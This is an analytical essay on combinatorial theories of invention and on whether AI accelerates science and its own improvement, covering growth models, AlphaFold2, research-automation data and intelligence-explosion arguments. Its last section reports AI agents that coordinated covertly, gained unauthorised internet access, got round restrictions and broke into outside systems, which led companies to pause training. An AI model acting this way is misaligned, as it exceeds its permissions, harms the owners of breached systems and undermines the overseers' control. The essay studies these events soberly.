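Arthur sets human activity aside when he describes technology as creating itself, and several reviewers think he sets aside too much. The computer scientist Alan Dix (2012) compares him with the historian George Basalla, whose *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) stresses continuity between devices. Dix finds Arthur stronger on components, which Basalla hardly discusses, but thinks both men underrate ingenuity. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was running in 1712, and Dix credits James Watt's ingenuity for the far better engine that came some 60 years later.

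A missing component explains part of that delay. Watt thought of the separate condenser in 1765, but he could not sell a satisfactory engine until John Wilkinson bored accurate cylinders for it about ten years later. This doesn't explain why nobody had improved Newcomen's engine in this way during the previous half century. Watt's ingenuity doesn't explain it either, unless one can say why nobody equally ingenious turned to the problem sooner.

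Dix also complains that Arthur pays more attention to the parts inside a device than to the things that must surround it. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. According to Basalla, this was sensible, because the terrain was unsuitable and they had no good draught animals. People in the Near East and North Africa gave up wheeled transport between about 300 and 700, after using carts for centuries. They still had every component of a cart, so the stock of parts can't explain why they stopped. Arthur could say that the opportunity niche had closed, but it closed largely because of geography and the cost of the alternatives.

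Mario Pansera's *Homo Sapiens, historia de una especie particularmente inventiva* (2010) uses Arthur's model to explain why China and Japan, which made excellent steel, did not develop the steam engine or the railway. He says they lacked the "critical mass" of other technologies. But he doesn't name the missing ones, and his only evidence that they were missing is that no railway appeared, which is the circularity that critics complain of. The explanation would become testable if he named a component that China lacked and showed that engines followed wherever people had it.

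Pansera thinks that invention depends on more than existing components, and that culture, access to resources and ease of exchanging knowledge have made some times and places more favourable to it. Koppl and colleagues give institutions a smaller role. They retell Petronius's story of a craftsman who shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass and is killed in case the invention makes gold worthless. In their model, such interference lowers the success rate of invention and so only delays the takeoff. But the length of that delay is unknown, and it is most of what a historian needs to explain about why industrialisation began when and where it did.

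Gordon objects that Arthur neglects who pays for technologies, and the class interests and politics that make some develop faster than others. He expects anti-ageing creams, for example, to develop much faster than cheap mosquito nets. His favourite chapters are those on everyday engineering and invention. Both judgements seem fair. Those chapters describe well how an engineer gets from a problem to a device, but they don't examine how the problem was chosen, which was usually by someone with money.

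### Can the account predict anything?

Arthur's defenders can point to three predictions: a device can't appear before its parts exist, the order of discovery affects what people build next, and several people should often invent the same thing at about the same time.

The claim that a technology cannot appear before its parts is close to a truism, since nobody could build a triode amplifier before the triode. It becomes informative if one measures how long people took to build the technology once the last part was available. The transformer took about a year and the laser printer about twelve, while the Aztecs had the parts for a cart but never built one. Parts seem to limit how early a technology can appear without determining when it does.

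Order clearly matters in Arthur and Polak's simulation, but history happened only once, so there is little to compare. Dix cites the economic historian Robert Fogel, who found no clear financial advantage for railways over canals in the American Midwest. On Dix's reading, railways won because an early lead reinforced itself. This supports the idea that early events can decide later ones, but it is more about which technology people adopted than which they could invent.

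Simultaneous invention has the most evidence. Aronson thinks Arthur's view helps to explain it, and Ogburn and Thomas list 148 cases. But some coincidences would occur by chance. Suppose 1,000 inventions are within reach and inventors make 1,000 successful attempts, each at a randomly chosen one. On average, 264 inventions will have two or more inventors. With only 500 attempts, about 90 will. The number of coincidences therefore depends heavily on how many people are trying. The list also leaves out inventions that only one person made, so it can't show how common simultaneous invention is.

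Cases where several people independently invented the same thing also don't favour Arthur's account over a Darwinian one. If an invention needs only a small change to a familiar device, many people can make that change too. These cases do count against the belief that each great invention had to wait for one particular genius.

The timing of individual cases is more revealing. Ogburn and Thomas's list includes sunspots, which Galileo and three other observers reported independently around 1611, about three years after the telescope appeared. Nobody had a pressing need to know about sunspots, so the telescope is the obvious explanation for the timing. This is good evidence that one technology makes further discoveries possible, although the discovery of sunspots was not itself a combination of parts.

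Surgical anaesthesia is harder to explain this way. Two Americans, Crawford Long in 1842 and William Morton in 1846, independently began to use ether for operations. Surgical patients had always wanted relief from pain, and chemists had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century, so neither a new need nor a new component explains why the two men began within four years of each other. Long had noticed that guests at ether parties hurt themselves without feeling it, and Morton knew a fellow dentist who had seen the same thing at a laughing-gas show.

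## Does AI make the search for useful combinations faster?

Crawford Long and William Morton each connected an effect that people had noticed at parties and shows with a problem in surgery. To make such a connection, someone has to know about both things and suspect that they belong together. AI could help with either step, by giving researchers access to more existing knowledge or by predicting which combinations are worth trying.

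Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, include both kinds of help, access and prediction, in a model of economic growth. Tools that search the scientific literature improve access, and programs such as Atomwise, which picks out promising drug molecules from an enormous number of candidates, improve prediction.

### A formula for access and prediction

The model represents the burden of knowledge by assuming that each researcher can reach A^κ of the A ideas in the world's stock of knowledge, where κ is between 0 and 1. If A is 10,000 and κ is 0.5, a researcher can reach 100 ideas, or 1 per cent of the stock. If the stock grows to a million, the researcher can reach 1,000 ideas, but only 0.1 per cent of the stock.

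The number of combinations the researcher faces is:

Z = 2^(A^κ)

A hundred ideas give about 10^30 combinations. If a better search tool raises κ from 0.5 to 0.55, the researcher can reach about 158 ideas, which give more than 10^47. Most of these combinations are useless, and other people have already found some of the useful ones. Another formula therefore turns combinations into discoveries:

new ideas per researcher = β × (Z^θ − 1) / θ

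Here β sets the general level of output, and θ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the researcher can search. If θ is 1, discoveries rise roughly in proportion to the number of combinations. As θ falls towards 0, (Z^θ − 1) / θ approaches the natural logarithm of Z, which is about 0.69 × A^κ, so output grows only in proportion to the number of ideas within reach.

Agrawal and colleagues compare this limit to a researcher who starts from a combination that works and changes one idea at a time. With 100 ideas, there are only 100 such changes. Prediction tools raise θ by letting the researcher search further from the starting point. Even small increases in θ have large effects. If β is 1 and the researcher can reach 100 ideas, output is about 69 when θ is 0, 620 when it is 0.05 and 10,230 when it is 0.1.

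For L researchers, with the exponent λ allowing for duplicated work, a θ of 0 gives:

new knowledge per year = 0.69 × β × L^λ × A^κ

This is the standard knowledge production function, with κ in place of φ. In this model, doubling the stock of knowledge doesn't double each researcher's output, because researchers can reach only a shrinking share of it.

In the model, better access permanently raises the growth rate of knowledge. If λ is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, raising κ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases long-run growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent. Better prediction speeds up growth only for a time, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any search technology to handle, which returns θ to 0. If θ stayed even slightly above 0, growth would eventually accelerate without limit.

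They find their assumption appealing because it avoids that outcome, which would break any reasonable growth model. This is a sensible modeling choice, but it means we can't use the model to learn whether AI will speed up growth permanently. That depends on whether prediction tools can keep up with the number of combinations, and the model assumes they can't.

The formula also seems to overstate the gains from collaboration when θ is above 0. Suppose two researchers can each reach 100 ideas, with no overlap. If θ is 0.05, the formula implies that they produce about 16 times as much together as separately, a gain few real partnerships can achieve.

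The model also has no separate step for experiments, so better prediction turns directly into discoveries. In a later paper, *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into stages and find that AI helps some much more than others. They describe AI tools as strong aids to design and subtler aids to coming up with questions. They also contrast biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where anomalies are sparse.

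### When competitors have AI too

Even if AI makes distant ideas easier to combine, firms may not want to combine them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how distant the ideas they combine are. Distant combinations succeed less often but bring larger improvements. A firm that succeeds has a monopoly until another firm's innovation displaces it.

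AI makes distant ideas easier to combine. In the model's baseline settings, choosing ideas one unit further apart cuts the success rate by 63 per cent without AI, but by only 39 per cent if AI does half of the research tasks. However, AI also helps competitors and draws more firms into research, so monopolies don't last as long.

Shorter monopolies favour small steps only because the model assumes that distant combinations open up more opportunities for other firms. A firm that joins two distant fields therefore attracts more of the competitors who will replace it. In the baseline settings, firms combine more distant fields as AI takes over more tasks, until it does about 80 per cent of them. Beyond that point, firms move back towards closer combinations. In another setting, where distant innovations create even more opportunities, the turning point comes at about 25 per cent.

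The model assumes that distant combinations open up more opportunities than close ones. Without this assumption, automation would never make firms choose closer combinations. Clancy's patent study gives the assumption some indirect support, since inventors made more use of related combinations after someone patented one. But the study didn't compare distant combinations with close ones.

Smaller steps need not slow growth, because they can come more often. In the baseline settings, knowledge growth keeps rising as AI does more of the tasks, while in the other setting it peaks when AI does about 70 per cent of them. Bazzichi and colleagues also show that if each innovation increases the stock of knowledge by less than about 172 per cent, society would gain if firms combined ideas slightly further apart. Firms don't, because they ignore what people will gain from future discoveries. The researchers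 suggest that longer protection for innovators might encourage bolder research.

### More papers, closer together

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and checked a sample of the results against experts' judgements. It found about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

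To measure breadth, the team used another language model to place each paper as a point in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together. Samples of AI papers typically covered 4.63 per cent less of this space than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. This suggests that researchers gathered around popular results without building on each other's work.

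Data availability seems to explain much of the narrowing, since researchers used AI most where they already had plenty of data. A topic's funding and original impact made almost no difference.

These results compare AI papers with other papers, so they don't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it would have without AI. Over the whole period, AI papers were too small a share of the total to have narrowed the overall range of topics much. Some of the clustering may also come from shared vocabulary, because two papers that describe a neural network will look more alike even if one is about rocks and the other about cells.

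Ambitious researchers may be quicker to take up AI, which could explain part of the difference in productivity. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage among scientists with similar early careers, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of their evidence also predates large language models. The most common methods included support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are much older ways of finding patterns in data.

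*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to combine existing knowledge in more novel ways, though the results depend on how researchers use it. This can be true alongside the narrowing. If a hundred papers each apply neural networks to a different material for the first time, every one makes a new combination, but together they could still cover less ground than a hundred papers that each use a different method.

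*The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) predicts that AI will first reduce the variety of ideas and later help people combine them across fields. Ghafouri reasons that AI puts specialised knowledge into standard language, which outsiders can understand and use more easily. The later benefit would come only if people actively select and rework what AI produces. Ghafouri presents no new data, so the prediction is still a conjecture.

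### What biologists did with AlphaFold2

AlphaFold2 provides better evidence of cause and effect, because its predictions reached researchers suddenly and added much more information about some proteins than others. Google DeepMind's program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Determining a shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes.

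Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied a database of about 570,000 proteins, chosen largely for their scientific importance. Experimenters had already determined the shapes of only 8 per cent of them, and for these AlphaFold2's predictions added little. Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups changed after AlphaFold2, leaving out papers that mainly reported a protein's shape. Papers about proteins whose shapes had not been determined by experiment increased by 16 to 25 per cent relative to papers about the others, and were much more likely to cite AlphaFold.

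Here AI moved attention towards less-studied subjects. This may be compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because AlphaFold2 supplied data where researchers had lacked it. But the increase is relative, so some of it could reflect biologists switching from familiar proteins to unfamiliar ones without doing more research overall.

Mohnen and Gans found that the experiments that determine protein shapes narrowed after AlphaFold2. Experimenters more often showed known kinds of protein in new positions or interacting with other molecules, and less often studied new families of protein or found new types of fold. Biologists in general could explore more proteins, even though the specialists who determine shapes explored fewer new kinds.

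AlphaFold2 did not replace the specialists, who have continued to publish new shapes at about the same rate. One reason may be that AlphaFold2 usually predicts a protein's default shape, whereas researchers often need its shape when it binds to a drug or another protein. A comparison cited by Hill and Stein also found that AlphaFold had meaningfully misplaced about 10 per cent of the amino acids whose positions it predicted with the highest confidence.

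Many experimenters use predicted protein shapes in their own work. In X-ray crystallography, researchers work backward from a pattern of scattered X-rays to the shape that produced it, which is easier if they start from a similar shape, whether known or predicted. For proteins with no similar known shape, the share of results that used this shortcut rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. Researchers still had to grow the crystals and take them to a specialised X-ray facility.

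### Who made the combination?

Andrea Pauli's laboratory used an AlphaFold prediction to help explain how sperm and eggs fuse. The team had found that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the shape of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. This led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a group that recognises Bouncer. They then confirmed this with experiments.

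Pauli's team supplied the question, the earlier discovery of Bouncer and the experiments, while AlphaFold supplied a missing component. The program had learned to make such predictions from protein shapes that other scientists had determined over several decades. This is an example of accumulation, because existing results became part of a tool that helped produce a new one.

It is harder to say what AI contributed to a discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026. Reuters reported the company's statement that its model Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. But a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

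If the group is right, Claude got some of the main ingredients from people who already understood them, but it could still have made a useful connection that they had missed. Comparing Claude's proposal with the findings the group gave it would show whether the proposal contained a new link. It would also matter who chose the problem and who tested the answer in a laboratory.

### Generating ideas and testing them

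Language models can produce new combinations very easily, but many of their ideas are alike. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked more than a hundred researchers in natural language processing to write research ideas or to review ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those written by the experts. But when the model generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

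In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tried to make AI-generated research ideas more varied. They gave several AI agents the research backgrounds of real authors and had them search the literature and criticise each other's proposals. The agents' ideas were more varied and novel than those from earlier methods, and their estimated quality fell between that of rejected and accepted papers at a major machine-learning conference.

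But the 2024 study tested only proposals, and a proposal can sound original without working. In a follow-up, Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. When reviewers judged the results, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, even on novelty. Newer models may do better, but the follow-up shows why reviewers' first impressions are a poor substitute for trying the ideas.

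The benefit of AI depends on whether it produces more candidates or better ones. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 compounds a year and one in 1,000 works. It finds one useful compound every ten years on average, and a program that suggests a million more compounds of the same quality doesn't change that rate. But if a program ranks the compounds well enough that one in 100 of those tested works, the laboratory finds about one a year without running more experiments.

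Drug research after AlphaFold2 shows how a later step can hold up progress. Hill and Stein looked for an increase in published tests of whether small molecules bind to the proteins whose shapes had been newly predicted. Such tests are an early step in finding a drug. They found no increase in the first three years, although their estimates are imprecise and drug companies don't publish many of their tests. They suggest that biologists first need to learn more about what these proteins do. A predicted shape may show where a molecule could attach, but not whether attaching it there would help a patient.

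Experiments are a much smaller obstacle when a computer can run the test, as it could for Arthur and Polak's logic circuits. In biology, experiments also limit how good the predictions can become, because AI systems learn from experimental results. If experimenters study fewer new protein families, as Mohnen and Gans found, later systems will have less data on the proteins least like those already known.

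## Does AI capability accumulate by itself?

In AI research, unlike in biology, a computer can run many of the experiments. An AI system that thinks of a faster way to train a small neural network can write the code, run it and get the result within hours. If AI systems do this research well, they can help build better AI systems, which may then do this research even better. AI therefore looks like the technology most likely to drive its own growth.

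People mean at least three things when they talk about AI improving itself. The first is that each model supplies parts for the next, as when developers use an older model to write practice problems for a newer one. This is the accumulation claim applied to AI, and it already happens. It isn't unique to AI, since engineers have long used computers to design better chips. The second is that AI does a growing share of the research. The third, and most demanding, is that capability would keep growing even if nobody added researchers, chips or money, or approved the next training run. Only the third would be fully self-driving accumulation. The second could happen without it, since a company could hand all its research to AI and still need more chips every year to keep up the pace.

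### When the feedback is strong enough

The knowledge production function, δ × L^λ × A^φ, shows when AI's work on AI would be enough to speed up progress. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and L for research effort, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The equation then becomes:

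new knowledge per year = constant × A^(λ + φ)

The outcome now depends on λ + φ, rather than on φ alone as it did when the number of researchers was fixed, because AI researchers multiply as the software improves. Growth explodes if the sum is above 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1 and slows down if it is below 1. A lower φ can therefore be enough for exponential or explosive growth.

Suppose λ is 0.75 and φ is 0.5, which add up to 1.25. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 16 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take about 10, 8.5 and 7 months, and the tenth takes about two and a half months. In the equation, infinitely many doublings fit into a little over six years, although real software would reach some limit first. If φ is 0 instead, the sum is 0.75 and each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the one before. If the first still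 takes 12 months, the tenth takes nearly five years.

AI does all the research in both examples, so full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that it need not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

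*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) writes the same condition as a ratio, r = λ / (1 − φ), which must be greater than 1. In the first example r is 1.5, and in the second it is 0.75. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They acknowledge the estimates rest on limited data. Companies were also buying far more computing power as their software improved, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from research effort.

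The equation also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT language model. The paper therefore distinguishes an AI system's capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, which is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Running more copies of a system gets more done on the tasks it can already do, but may not help with the rest.

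### A part of the research that AI can't do

Suppose that research also needs experiments on a fixed number of chips, and that the chips start to limit progress once the software in the first example is 16 times as efficient as at the start. The first four doublings still take 12, 10, 8.5 and 7 months. After that, extra AI researchers add nothing, so progress depends only on φ. The fifth doubling takes nearly 8 months, the sixth takes 11, and each later one takes about 41 per cent longer than the one before.

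People can be a bottleneck too. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled an economy that automates more and more of the work of invention. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* explains their result with a simpler example, in which each step of technological progress takes twice as many inventor-years as the last. If the number of human inventors doubles every century, society completes one step a century. If robots do all the inventing and each step lets society build ten times as many robots, each step takes a fifth as long as the one before, so the steps take a century, twenty years, four years and then less than one.

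The result is very different if invention consists of many essential tasks and robots take over only 2.3 per cent of the remaining ones each year. People who lose a task move to the tasks that are left. Together with population growth of 0.7 per cent, this raises the number of people on each remaining task by 3 per cent a year, so it doubles about every 23 years. Society climbs one step in that time, whether robots do 1 per cent of the tasks or 99 per cent. Until robots do every task, growth depends on how quickly people hand over the remaining ones, not on how many they have already handed over.

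Clancy notes that this depends on every task being essential. If scientists could make the same discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more data analysis, robots that only analysed data could still make growth accelerate.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate these limits. They treat tasks as "weak links", so a shortage of one limits total output however abundant the others are. In their main case, making all of today's software tasks infinitely productive would raise American output by less than 1 per cent. Doing the same for half of all labour, which accounts for about a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth.

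They then simulated future economic growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. In that case, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks.

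The simulation can explode even though λ is 1 and φ is −2, which add up to much less than 1. This is because research input rises more than proportionally with the stock of ideas. Better ideas improve machines, machines raise output, and higher output pays for more research and more machines. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary, and they estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, several of their historical results become much weaker.

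Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are less worried about bottlenecks. Their model links several research sectors, so progress in one can help the others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough.

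The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly AI will take over the hardest tasks, and whether some will always need people. Clancy's example gives steady growth because robots take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If that fraction kept rising, growth could accelerate. Jones and Tonetti get explosive growth when automation is fast enough. Past automation is weak evidence on either question if AI can learn new tasks much faster than earlier machines could, but nobody has yet shown that it can learn the hardest parts of research that quickly.

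### What AI already does in AI research

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an early example of AI improving the process that produces it. The system uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to propose changes to a program, then tests each new version and keeps the best ones as starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

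Gemini therefore helped to speed up its successors' training. But the gap between 23 per cent and 1 per cent implies that this calculation took only about a twentieth of the training time, so even eliminating it would have saved no more than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts "growth spurts" in AI research for this reason. AI may rapidly improve the parts that are easiest to test, until they approach their limits or the other parts limit overall progress.

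Chan and colleagues also cite broader measurements that Anthropic has published of its own research. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and it benefits commercially if people think its models are good at research.

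Neither number measures how much faster the research went. Suppose that writing code takes up 40 per cent of a researcher's time. If AI did all of it instantly, the researcher would get through projects about 1.7 times as fast. Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that three things determine how much AI speeds up a field: its share of research tasks, how productive it is at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

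By Clancy's reasoning, the speed of the change at Anthropic matters more than the 26 per cent of work that AI now leads. The share of work that AI did not lead fell from about 99 to 74 per cent in roughly half a year, a drop of about a quarter. In Clancy's example, the same change would take more than twelve years. But the index counts work that people still supervised, and the easiest work probably went first.

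An independent test had less favorable results. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general failure rate, but they fit the view that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging it. Charles Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can calculate very quickly, but people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

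AI may be improving at that too. Anthropic compared the next steps its models chose in a research project with those human researchers chose. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from about half the time for models from 2025.

The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that any of this amounts to an explosion. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues, who are much more worried about an explosion, report that GPT-6 failed some OpenAI research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also describe AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady. So far, AI's growing share of the work has not produced an obvious acceleration.

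### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and eight co-authors tried to calculate this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI can keep going without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

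They assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both recently tripled each year. On their figures, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. For AI alone to keep up the pace, those 7 points must triple research effort, so that the next tripling of efficiency takes no longer than the last. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

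The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent a point, whereas 15 per cent a point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

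They call this a rough calculation, and its result could easily change. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, an estimate they also cite, and everything else stays the same, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would pass it. But research effort may have been growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Companies have not published how they divide their research spending, so outsiders can't settle the question.

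The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did. The latest gain could therefore be well above the average. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

AI progress could start to amplify itself without anyone noticing. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback can become strong enough to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, much as growth in the TAP equation looks flat until shortly before it explodes. Progress can also be rapid without self-amplification, for instance if researchers were already very productive. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds that the standard growth equation can't show how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential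 growth. The trend in test scores, whether smooth or steep, is therefore weak evidence about whether an acceleration is coming.

An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can check each attempt, but improve more slowly at tasks whose results are slow or hard to judge. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate while the wider economy changed much less. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all of AI's abilities, although an efficient narrow system might also discover a method that improves AI's other abilities.

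### Chips, data and money

AI's progress so far has depended on rapid growth in outside inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. There is therefore no past example of AI capability growing quickly while these inputs stayed fixed.

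By one estimate, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. Millions of AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same chips. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest there would be no software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments can predict what will work at a large scale, compute is much less of a limit. Nobody knows which is the case, and AI researchers might find better ways to learn from small experiments.

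A single training run can also take three months or more. AI can make training more efficient or keep improving a finished model, but it is unclear how far either method can go. Data may run short as well. According to Chan and colleagues, the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, however, models can learn from their own successful attempts.

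AI could help supply more of its own inputs. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes feedback through better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. The research organisation subjectively estimates the chance that each could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. Chip production has the highest odds, but it also depends most on factories and power stations, which take years to build. Software can improve much faster, since a company can put a better model to work almost immediately.

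AI companies also need money for chips. If better models earn more, companies can buy more computing power and train still better models. But Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, rather than customers, still finance most of the leading companies' spending. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Gains of that size would not pay for computing power to grow several-fold every year. Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of economic models that automating research might not transform economic growth unless machines also take over production.

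### Who decides whether to continue?

Even a company with enough chips and money has to decide to start the next training run. In the summer of 2026, two leading companies temporarily decided not to. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to take tests of their hacking skills in isolation from one another. Instead, as Chan and colleagues describe, they coordinated on a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face.

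OpenAI then paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after discovering break-ins by its own models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

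These pauses are good evidence that people still controlled whether training continued, and that AI capability was not yet growing by itself in the strictest sense. They are weaker evidence that people can control its pace for long, because the companies paused after something had gone wrong, the summer pauses lasted only weeks, and some other work continued. The break-in at Hugging Face also happened without anyone's permission. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise they need to notice such problems.

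Competition could make longer pauses hard to sustain. A company that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers and investors, so each company may carry on even if all of them would prefer a general pause. A company that stops also falls further behind as feedback gets stronger. In the earlier example where λ + φ is 1.25, a rival that kept going would gain about 18 per cent in efficiency during a three-month pause at the start. By the tenth doubling, its efficiency would more than double during a pause of the same length.

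One company's pause may not slow the whole field much either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share improvements, the field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. But sharing also makes it easier to pause, because a company that stops training can later adopt what others have published. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the same summer, so competition doesn't always prevent pauses, at least for a few weeks after a serious incident.

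People outside the companies can also refuse permission. Local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Competition between AI companies puts less pressure on residents, who have no customers to lose to a rival laboratory. Governments could intervene more directly, but they would need to know what was happening, and companies use their newest models internally before anyone else sees them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their algorithms are improving.
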